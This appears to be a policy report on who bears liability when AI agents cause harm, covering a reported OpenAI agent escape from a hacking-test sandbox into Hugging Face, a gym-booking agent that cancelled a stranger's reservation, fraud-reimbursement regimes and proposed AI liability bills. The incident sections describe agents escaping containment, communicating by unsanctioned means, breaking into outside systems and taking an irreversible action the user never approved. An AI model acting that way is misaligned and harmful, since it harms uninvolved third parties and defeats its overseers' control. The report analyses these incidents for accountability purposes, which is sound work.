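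A more serious objection is that agents could make these general protections expensive. Suppose a shop gets 100,000 orders a month, and people cancel one in 200 of the orders they place themselves and one in 50 of those their agents place. Without agents, the shop handles 500 cancellations a month. If agents place a fifth of the orders, it handles 800 (400 of each kind). At $5 per cancellation, the extra 300 cost $1,500 a month. The shop doesn't know which customers use agents, so all its customers share that cost.

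That comes to 1.5 cents per order, which hardly justifies removing the protection. The cost would be higher for a hotel, which may be unable to resell a cancelled room. Recognition therefore matters mainly for deciding who pays. A provider that hides its agent has little right to complain that a site lacked safeguards for agents, and could reasonably be asked to bear more of the cost of mistakes. The provider's choice shouldn't count against the customer, who probably knows nothing about user-agent strings.

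Neither company has much reason to change first. Perplexity expects Amazon to block the Assistant if it identifies itself. Amazon earns money from advertising, so it has an interest in blocking the Assistant even when it is harmless. A provider has little reason to sign its agent's requests if services usually refuse them.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's live infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI said they were its own.

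OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, which it never intended to release, could hack. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack a real company.

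OpenAI's statement, its later technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure together give this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent reaching the internet when it should not |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to an intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own research systems |
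| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests after making some repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face's logs recorded more than 17,000 events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* puts the total at about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. The agents reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets. They also used four accounts on four other services.

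METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to work at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to a summary by Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had communicated by an unsanctioned method. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

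Both the sandbox and OpenAI's response to warnings failed. OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving more than six weeks before the attack, and it restarted the tests two days after finding an intrusion into its own systems. Its security team did discover the activity internally, as OpenAI said in its statement, but three days after the victim had disclosed it publicly.

### Who accepted responsibility?

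OpenAI identified the models as its own, let outsiders investigate, and published a technical report conceding that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also promised stronger isolation and monitoring, and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work. That is a fair amount of accountability, but OpenAI's July statement does not mention compensation, and neither METR nor Hugging Face could impose a penalty.

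Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

US states have been less forgiving. In a letter on 3 August, 15 attorneys general accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its isolated environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and pause tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run those tests responsibly. They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and privacy laws, which is a warning rather than a finding. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a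 subpoena for documents under the state's consumer protection laws.

The European Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the Commission's AI Office had decided the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents that began in tests.

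### Did OpenAI "access" Hugging Face?

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The nonprofit wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

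The nonprofit's suit against OpenAI relies on the same California hacking law that Amazon used, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The nonprofit has a much better case on access than Amazon had. If an agent is only a tool, a court has to look for the person using it. In Amazon's case that was a customer at a home computer, but no customer was involved in the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI chose the task and ran the agents on its own systems.

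Knowledge is harder to prove. The California law applies to someone who acts "knowingly and without permission", and OpenAI did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing. The earlier alerts may help the nonprofit because they suggest OpenAI knew its agents could get out, but knowing they could get out is different from knowing they had entered a particular company's computers.

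Legislators wrote hacking laws for people who break in on purpose. Negligence law fits an accidental escape better, because a court can ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care to contain its agents, regardless of what it knew at the time of the escape.

### An agent cancels a stranger's booking

In the Australian gym case, a customer named Andrew asked an agent to book classes for him. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude through a platform called OpenClaw, according to AusCERT's *Week in review* (2026). The agent soon told him that it had found a way to book classes weeks earlier than the gym allowed.

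Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that the agent replied that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". It had tested this on the person at the top of the list and removed that person. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, notes that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

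Andrew had asked for an unfair advantage, but a receptionist would have understood that he was only asking a question. The agent should have told him what was possible and stopped there, so the agent's side is at fault for the cancellation. The booking system is at fault for not checking that the reservation belonged to the account making the request. That basic check would have stopped a spiteful human as well as an agent, without the system having to tell them apart.

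The case also shows a risk in treating an agent as its user's tool. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Andrew would be the person who accessed the gym's system, even though he learned about the cancellation only afterwards. He would probably be safe from a hacking charge because the US law requires intent. But it would be hard to justify making him bear the whole loss when the companies that built and supplied the agent could have made it ask first.

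### What a victim owes its own users

Although Hugging Face was a victim, it still had duties to the users who had trusted it with their data. It repaired the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It told users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It apologised for the disruption and promised to contact anyone whose data the agents had reached.

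The company saw room for improvement too. After the agents spread through its systems over a weekend, it changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. A harmed user could fairly ask why it had not done so earlier.

Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It instead ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers, which a family hotel could not have done.

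The standard of care should therefore depend on what a business of that kind can reasonably do. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, and that two of the organisations did not notice. Missing such an intrusion does not prove carelessness, because the strongest models have now beaten a hardened test network. But a company that hasn't noticed a break-in can't warn its users, so whoever sent the agent has to tell the company promptly. A missing ownership check like the one at the gym is much harder to excuse, since even a small software company should know that customers must not be able to cancel each other's bookings.

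A service's careless security doesn't excuse the developer whose agent breaks in. The service owes its users reasonable security, and the developer separately owes everyone outside its laboratory an effort to keep its agents from breaking in. If weak security were a full defence, developers would have the least reason to be careful about the sites that are easiest to harm.

Suppose an escaped agent costs a small hosting company $200,000 in repairs and its customers another $50,000. A court finds the developer 80% at fault and the hosting company 20%, because the company had ignored a known flaw. The company could recover $160,000 of its own loss. Its customers did nothing wrong, so the company's carelessness should not reduce what they recover. In California they could collect the full $50,000 from the developer, which could then seek $10,000 from the hosting company. This assumes that the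 court allows the claims despite the rule on purely financial loss. The hosting company would bear $50,000 of the total loss, so it would still have good reason to repair known flaws.

### The sandbox is the developer's own environment

Unlike the developer in most cases where an agent causes harm, OpenAI can't say that it had no control over the environment in its test. It designed the sandbox, chose the models and set them a task that called for hacking. It could buy parts of the sandbox from other companies, but it decided how much to rely on them. Only OpenAI could have stopped the test when the alerts came.

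Hugging Face didn't know the test was taking place, so it had no chance to refuse, prepare or ask for payment. It could protect itself only as it does against any attacker.

Switching off the safeguards increased OpenAI's duty, because the sandbox then had to stop attacks that the model would normally have refused to make. OpenAI had a good reason to switch them off, since testing a model that keeps refusing may not reveal how dangerous it could be if misused. But it could have kept a separate system monitoring the agents. According to its technical report, the guardrails it uses in production would have recognised the incident as unsafe.

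The attorneys general went further and asked OpenAI to stop such tests. A long halt could leave developers and governments knowing less about what new models can do, so it makes more sense to continue the tests in a sandbox that can contain the models, even though this slows research. OpenAI said in July that it was adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", which suggests that some stronger protection had been available to a company willing to work more slowly.

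There is a good case for making a developer pay even for escapes that may happen despite every reasonable precaution, because it chose to run the test and benefits from the results, while the company its agents attack gets nothing. Strict liability would give that company little reason to stop taking care, which is the usual worry, since it has to defend its site against human attackers anyway.

The research exemption in the EU's AI Act is harder to defend for this kind of test than for most research. It lets laboratories run experiments without following rules meant for products, which is reasonable as long as any harm stays inside the laboratory. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts reject it, a developer would have fewer duties under the Act when testing a model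 with its safeguards off than when selling the same model with them on.

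## What happened when banks and platforms were made to pay for fraud?

A company can be well placed to stop harm that somebody else causes. Banks are one example, because a criminal who tricks someone into sending money needs one bank to send it and another to receive it. Britain and Singapore have made payment firms bear some of these losses, and the EU plans to make online platforms contribute too. Their experience is evidence of what might happen if service operators had to pay for harm done through agents.

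### Britain splits the loss between two banks

The British rule covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into making a bank transfer, for instance to buy a car that doesn't exist. The victim approves the payment, so it passes the bank's identity checks. Railway had a similar problem when it received a valid request to delete PocketOS's data.

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse customers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster, usually within five business days. The bank that received the money pays half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, sets out the main terms. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer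 who did not take enough care. If a fake seller cheats someone out of £5,000, the victim could get back £4,900, with each bank paying £2,450.

Many large banks had already signed a voluntary code, and in 2023 they repaid 68% of their customers' losses. Most other firms repaid far less. Receiving banks generally paid nothing, with or without the code, so the rule changed their position most. They are also the closest match to a website that an agent visits, because they usually have no contract with the victim but can act against a suspicious account.

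### How much victims get back

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims recovered £316 million, or 88% of the money in reimbursable claims, between October 2024 and March 2026. But almost a third of the 438,300 claims fell outside the rule. Frontier Economics counted many such losses and found that banks' repayments had risen from 54% to 65% of losses.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, covers even more, including international payments and larger businesses. The figures for early 2026 come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

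| Period | Lost to these scams | Returned to victims | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £583.2m | £257.7m | 44% |
| 2022 | £485.2m | £285.6m | 59% |
| 2023 | £459.7m | £287.3m | 62% |
| 2024 | £484.0m | £271.7m | 56% |
| 2025 | £576.4m | £354.3m | 61% |
| January to June 2026 | £316m | £205.7m | 65% |

On this wider measure, victims got back about the same share in 2025 as in 2023. The rule has clearly helped the people it covers, but it leaves out many victims.

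### Did the rule reduce fraud?

Losses in the table rose after the rule began, but Frontier Economics estimates that monthly losses were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a saving of £73 million a year.

UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. The difference matters most for investment scams, which victims may take 18 months on average to report, so many of those in UK Finance's 2025 figures probably happened before the rule existed. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total hardly changed, from about £352 million in 2023 to £355 million in 2025.

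UK Finance (2026) objects that counting scams by the date of the transaction misses the ones that surface slowly. Frontier Economics partly dealt with this by counting only scams that victims reported within six months, both before and after the change. That makes the comparison fair for scams that people notice quickly, but it can't show what happened to scams that take longer to surface.

The fall that Frontier Economics measured may not have lasted. In the newest figures, losses in the first half of 2026 were 22% higher than a year earlier, and cases rose by 25%. Delays in reporting explain less of the increase as time passes, and most cases were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice quickly when nothing arrives.

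It is also hard to show that the rule caused the fall. The rule applied to every payment firm at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics instead looked at which firms improved. The five that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Firms also said in interviews that the rule had led them to strengthen their checks or do so sooner.

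This is good evidence that the rule had some effect, because the firms with the most to lose improved the most. But firms with unusually high rates often move back towards the average anyway, and some had planned improvements before the rule. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule was "at least partially" responsible. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole reduction to the policy, which the evaluation does not establish.

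Criminals also seem to have moved some fraud to payments the rule doesn't cover. Personal losses from international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The consumer group Which? also points to growth in scams that use transfers within a single bank, which the rule also excludes.

Preventing fraud and handling claims cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, so the £73 million saving leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the slow scams fell at the same rate as the others, and the rule caused the whole increase in international fraud, the net result would range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was probably worth its cost, because fraud might otherwise have grown.

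If a duty covered only some websites, people who plant instructions for agents could move to unprotected ones, just as fraudsters can switch to international transfers. But a deletion delay at one host should not push accidental deletions onto another, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake isn't looking for an unprotected site.

### Caps and careless customers

The £85,000 cap has had little effect on most victims. More than 99% of reimbursable claims are below it, and it covers more than 95% of their total value. By contrast, Railway's enterprise contract caps the company's liability at a year's fees, however much a customer loses. A cap based on typical losses can protect a company from a ruinous claim and still give it a reason to prevent ordinary ones.

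The regulator sees no sign that customers have become much less careful, the moral hazard that critics of reimbursement worry about. Banks rejected about 3% of claims for carelessness over the first 18 months, and 2% in early 2026. But in a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed. The rule could not have made the rest less careful, so behaviour may change as more people learn about it.

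The low rejection rate also doesn't show that nearly everyone was careful. Banks told Frontier Economics that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its cases, while others never used it. Banks can't apply it to customers whose vulnerability made the scam harder to resist, and the share of claims in which they identified a vulnerable customer ranged from 2% to 38% across firms.

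A similar exception for agents would need clearer terms. For example, it might be fair to reduce a payout if the deployer gave an agent an unlimited token when the service offered a narrow one. If the only test were whether the customer had been "careful with AI", one service might refund Nora for her ten coffee grinders and another might refuse, even if she had done the same thing with both.

### Singapore checks the bank first, then the telecom company

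Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. It covers phishing, in which a criminal poses as a genuine organisation to obtain someone's login details, then uses them to take money. According to IMDA's *Public consultation on Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2023), it applies to transactions the customer did not authorise, so it would not cover the fake car seller in Britain. Deloitte notes that it also excludes scams that use malware.

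The framework sets duties for banks and mobile phone companies. Banks must, for example, notify customers of outgoing payments and wait 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token before allowing high-risk activity. After consulting the public, the government also required banks to watch for suspicious transactions, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*. Phone companies must block text messages that unauthorised senders send under a business's registered name and filter out messages with malicious links, according to MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework*.

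Suppose Mei receives a text message that appears to come from her bank. She follows the link and types in her password, and a thief takes S$8,000. The framework settles her claim in this order:

1. The bank checks whether it met its duties. If it failed to notify her of the payment, it pays her the full S$8,000.
2. If the bank did everything on its list, the phone company checks its own duties. If it had no filter for malicious links, it pays the full S$8,000.
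3. If both companies met their duties, neither pays under the framework, and Mei bears the loss.

If both companies failed, the bank pays because it comes first. If the thief had contacted Mei by email, there would be no phone company to check. Mondaq's *Combatting payment account fraud* adds that payouts have no cap and that customers who get nothing can still go to a disputes centre or to court. Mei may need to, since the bank itself first decides whether it broke its duties.

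This order avoids the weakness that Schäfer and Schönenberger identified in fixed shares, including equal splits like Britain's. Suppose a yearly check would cost a bank £60 and prevent £100 of fraud. A British bank that bears half the loss would save only £50, so the check wouldn't pay for itself. If Singapore listed the same check as a duty, a bank without it could owe the full £100.

However, a Singaporean bank that has met every duty gains nothing under the framework by doing more, whereas a British bank saves money whenever it prevents a covered scam, even if the regulator never thought of the method. Splitting losses in fixed shares is therefore better when nobody yet knows which safeguards work, and listing duties is better when some clearly do. Deletion delays and protection against duplicate charges are old and well understood, so they could be listed as duties, but nobody could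 write an equally reliable list of ways to stop an agent from misreading a page.

The British rule also protects victims much better. Mei could be just as careful as a British customer and still lose everything, because her refund depends on finding a company that broke a duty.

### The EU plans to make platforms repay banks

Neither system charges the online platforms where many scams begin. In 2025, 66% of the British cases that UK Finance could examine started online, though they accounted for only 32% of the losses. These figures rely on what victims remember, and banks have an interest in sharing the cost. But a platform may show a fraudulent advertisement for weeks before a customer tries to pay, which is when the bank first sees the scam.

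The EU's Payment Services Regulation would make some platforms compensate payment firms for fraud. The European Commission proposed it in June 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. The agreement becomes law only when both institutions formally adopt it, and the new duties start more than a year later. Platforms therefore owed payment firms nothing under the reform in December 2026. In a Reuters article about the 2025 loss figures, Seers described Britain as still the only country to require reimbursement for authorised payment fraud.

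Under the agreement, a payment firm must refund a customer who was tricked by someone posing as that firm, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and to the firm. If the fraud involved content that an online platform had been told about but left up, the platform must repay the payment firm.

Suppose a customer loses €3,000 to a fake bank page on a social network. The bank refunds the customer and reports the page, but the network ignores the report, and a second customer loses €3,000. The bank refunds the second customer too, and can recover that refund from the network, but it bears the first loss itself. Neither customer has to sue the network or prove what it knew.

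This approach would suit some cases of prompt injection. A shop can reasonably say that it didn't know about an instruction hidden in a review, but that excuse is much weaker after someone reports it. The approach would do nothing for the first victim, and little against an attacker who posts a new review each day. It also wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because there was no harmful content to report.

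### When an agent makes the payment

Fraud rules depend on what the customer authorised, which is harder to establish when an agent pays. The British rule protects consumers who are deceived by criminals. It is unclear whether the rule covers a consumer when a fake shop deceives only their agent. It would not cover Nora's purchase of ten grinders, because the shop was genuine and her agent made a mistake.

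Card payments have a separate system for disputes, called chargebacks. A customer complains to the bank that issued the card, which can take the money back from the shop through the shop's bank. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence that the customer approved the purchase. If a thief uses a stolen card number online, the shop usually bears the loss. The loss generally moves to the card's issuer if the payment passed an extra identity check, such as approval in a banking app.

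Several companies launched systems in 2025 that record what a customer has allowed an agent to buy:

| System | How it records permission | What can stop an excessive charge |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Visa receives the customer's payment instructions | Visa compares the charge with them |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A substitute card number belongs to one registered agent | Limits that the customer sets |
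| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | The customer digitally signs a "mandate" | The shop or payment firm checks the mandate |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment token works at one shop | A maximum amount and an expiry time |

AP2 has the most detailed record. If Nora is present, she signs the final basket. If she wants the agent to buy without her, she signs an instruction in advance, such as "one coffee grinder, up to $150". The payment network also receives a record showing that an agent was involved and whether she was present.

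If she signed a basket of ten grinders without reading it, the shop would have excellent evidence against her. If she signed only the advance instruction, the record would show that the order exceeded it, which would help her as a token with a $150 limit would. With OpenAI and Stripe's token, the $1,500 charge would fail because it is over the token's maximum.

None of this helps much if the agent buys the wrong grinder for $140, because the signature is valid and the price is within the limit. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a purchase doesn't count as unauthorised if whoever made it had actual or apparent authority. Nora would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

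These systems launched under the existing dispute rules. AP2 provides evidence, but who pays still depends on the card network's rules and the law. Under OpenAI and Stripe's protocol, the shop remains the seller and handles refunds and chargebacks. A shop may therefore bear the cost of an agent's mistake without any right to recover it from the agent provider. Under the British rule, by contrast, the victim's bank can collect half the refund from the other bank.

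### Banks are few and licensed, but websites are neither

Frontier Economics could cover 95% of the British market for instant bank transfers by requesting data from 23 firms. The regulator can require such firms to report their claims and pay each other. But nobody has a list of the websites that agents visit, and most of the sites' owners need no licence. A family hotel with a booking page could not run a claims department or decide within five days whether a guest's agent had made a mistake.

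The burden was uneven even among payment firms. Reimbursement costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue at most of the firms Frontier Economics examined, but rose by 2.6% of revenue at one. A small website has fewer customers to spread a large loss across.

Stolen money is also easier to measure than most of the harm agents do. When a thief takes £5,000, both banks know the amount and can split the loss. PocketOS and Railway would have had to agree on what three months of missing bookings were worth and how much of the loss a recent backup would have prevented.

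A bank transfer always has a sending bank and a receiving bank, which already settle payments between themselves. An agent's task may involve a model developer, an agent provider and six websites that have no way to bill one another. Large cloud hosts and online marketplaces are much more like banks, because they are few enough for a regulator to identify and already have accounts with the businesses they serve.

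## Should regulation give platform operators duties toward agents?

A bill before the US Senate would require the largest online platforms to give AI agents access and require the agents to be loyal and careful. It doesn't specify who pays when agents make mistakes. Other American proposals would make developers pay. EU law already gives many service operators general security duties.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

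Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The U.S. Senate's entry for the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. Warner's office set out the details in an earlier discussion draft, also titled *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, describes the same main parts in the introduced bill.

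The draft covers consumer-facing services, such as shops, banks and social networks, that had more than 50 million US customers in any month of the past year. Users could appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings for them. The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms" and could not give its own agent better access than a competitor's.

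Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents used the interface. The FTC could let them register by attesting that they comply, and would have 180 days to evaluate each registration. The draft doesn't require agents to wait for the evaluation, so an agent could apparently shop for people for almost six months before anyone checked it. People who run an agent only for themselves count as providers, so they would also have to register.

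The draft divides the main security duties like this:

| Subject | Platform | Agent or its provider |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Set security and privacy standards for agents where a threat makes them necessary | Protect the user's data and never use it for advertising |
| Harm | Report suspected breaches of those standards to the FTC | Avoid foreseeable harm to the user and act as a prudent person would |
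| Permission | No specific duty, but it may exclude an agent whose user has withdrawn consent | Follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations |
| Records | Publish the standards through the FTC, and report each refusal of access under them | Keep a real-time record of actions for the user |

The platform's duties protect the platform and its data from agents. They don't require the platform to make deletions reversible or to let a customer check an order, so they would do little about an agent's unintentional mistake.

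Suppose the shop where Nora's agent ordered ten coffee grinders was large enough for the draft to cover it. Her agent would have broken its duty to follow her directions, and the provider's terms of service could not waive that duty. But the draft only lets Nora complain to the FTC and gives her no new right to sue. It attributes an agent's violations to the provider when they form a "pattern or practice", so one mistaken order might have no consequences for anyone but Nora.

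The draft would have the FTC set up a working group on harm that agents cause through "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government, but its mandate does not mention consumers or include deciding who should bear a loss. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one far more expensive than expected. The draft does not settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent provider should pay the difference, or when an agent can legally bind its user.

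The draft lets a platform recover some of its costs by charging agents that exceed reasonable limits on use. The fee must be proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of giving them access. A shop might therefore charge a provider more if the provider's agents visit often and cause many cancellations, instead of spreading that cost over all the shop's customers.

### Letting agents in and keeping their users safe

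Warner's bill is mainly meant to promote competition. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) compares it with a 1968 ruling that made US telephone companies let customers attach other companies' devices to the network. She says the bill is also meant to stop platforms from supplying "double agents", which appear to serve the customer but really serve the platform. Warner has been proposing related rules since 2019 (DLA Piper, 2026).

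A duty to admit agents can make people less safe if nothing else changes. A platform that now blocks agents would have to open an interface that lets them spend money and change account settings. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how far this would expand the platform's attack surface, the number of places where an attacker could try to get in.

On its own, a duty to keep agents' users safe could lead platforms to block agents. If a shop had to pay for agents' mistakes but could refuse to serve agents, refusing would often be the cheapest way to comply. People with disabilities who rely on an agent to shop would lose access. A legislature that wants both access and safety has to require platforms to accept agents and to protect their users, or choose safeguards that platforms must give every customer, whether or not they use an agent.

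Warner's draft is meant to stop platforms from using security as an excuse to exclude agents. A platform that refuses an agent on security grounds must give its reasons to the provider and the FTC, which publishes them. The provider then has 14 days to correct the problem and can appeal to the FTC. The platform may keep the agent out during that time, and the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal. A new shopping agent could miss a whole Christmas season because of a refusal that the FTC later overturns.

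Registration would also help a platform recognise agents. In a summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. Under the draft, NIST, the US standards agency, would have to identify or develop standards for limited-scope credentials that users can revoke. If those standards let Nora set a spending limit, the shop's system could reject an order for $1,500.

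But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not cover agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. It is written for agents that enter through a separate channel. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling in Perplexity's favour, a provider might prefer to keep using the browser and avoid the register.

Goodman sees two further obstacles, one technical and one political. Nobody can yet produce a fully reliable record of why an agent did something, and an honest misunderstanding of what a user wants may look just like disloyalty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, so an FTC that decides which AI agents may operate would be less independent than the bill seems to assume.

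### American proposals that target developers

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is in Chinese, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity, to create criminal and civil liability for two groups:

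- An agent's operator, meaning whoever runs the agent rather than the website it visits, would be liable for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.

The phrase "should have known" matters because the present law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. Under the bill, if a developer's tests had shown that its model could hack, the developer could not defend itself by saying it never meant the model to attack anyone. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help Nora, whose agent placed a valid order.

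Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a broader proposal. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, a standard known as strict liability.

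An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that a deployer could ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer was available and solvent. That condition matters for agents because many small companies build them, and some will not survive long enough to pay damages.

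The Trump administration also wants developers to be liable, but without new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has argued that existing liability law works better than regulation. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

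Existing law, however, may not make the creators liable. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anyone being liable. Hawley disagrees with the White House and has called for new regulation, which puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

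Senate negotiators have also worked on a wider bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their September draft includes a duty of care for AI companies and would override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the bill might displace California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy.

As their sponsors and the press describe them, these proposals regulate the companies that make or run agents, and none requires service operators to limit the damage agents cause. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that a Senate hearing on 30 September considered how to harden government computer systems, but that would protect only the government's own services.

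### What EU law already requires

The EU's AI Act also puts its duties on the agent's side. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it against attacks, reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

The Act gives further duties to the provider of an AI system, which for an agent is usually the agent provider. If the system is "high-risk", the provider must manage its risks, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and make it resistant to attack. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Not all of these duties apply yet.

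Whether the Act treats a system as "high-risk" depends mostly on what people use it for. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and assessing whether someone can repay a loan. An agent that buys coffee grinders or edits code would not normally qualify, even if it can empty a bank account or delete a database. The Act regulates the model behind such an agent much more closely than the product built on it.

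The Act comes closest to regulating outside services in a rule about suppliers. A company that supplies a tool or service for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. A shop that an agent visits supplies nothing to the agent's provider, so this rule is unlikely to apply to the shop.

Service operators do have security duties under other EU laws, which legislators wrote without agents in mind:

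| EU law | Who must comply | Relevant duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Cloud hosts, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks, mostly medium-sized or larger | Manage security risks, including through backups and access control | Concerned mainly with attacks and failures, not a customer's valid request |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations of any size that handle personal data | Protect the data against accidental loss, and be able to restore it after an incident | Covers personal data only |
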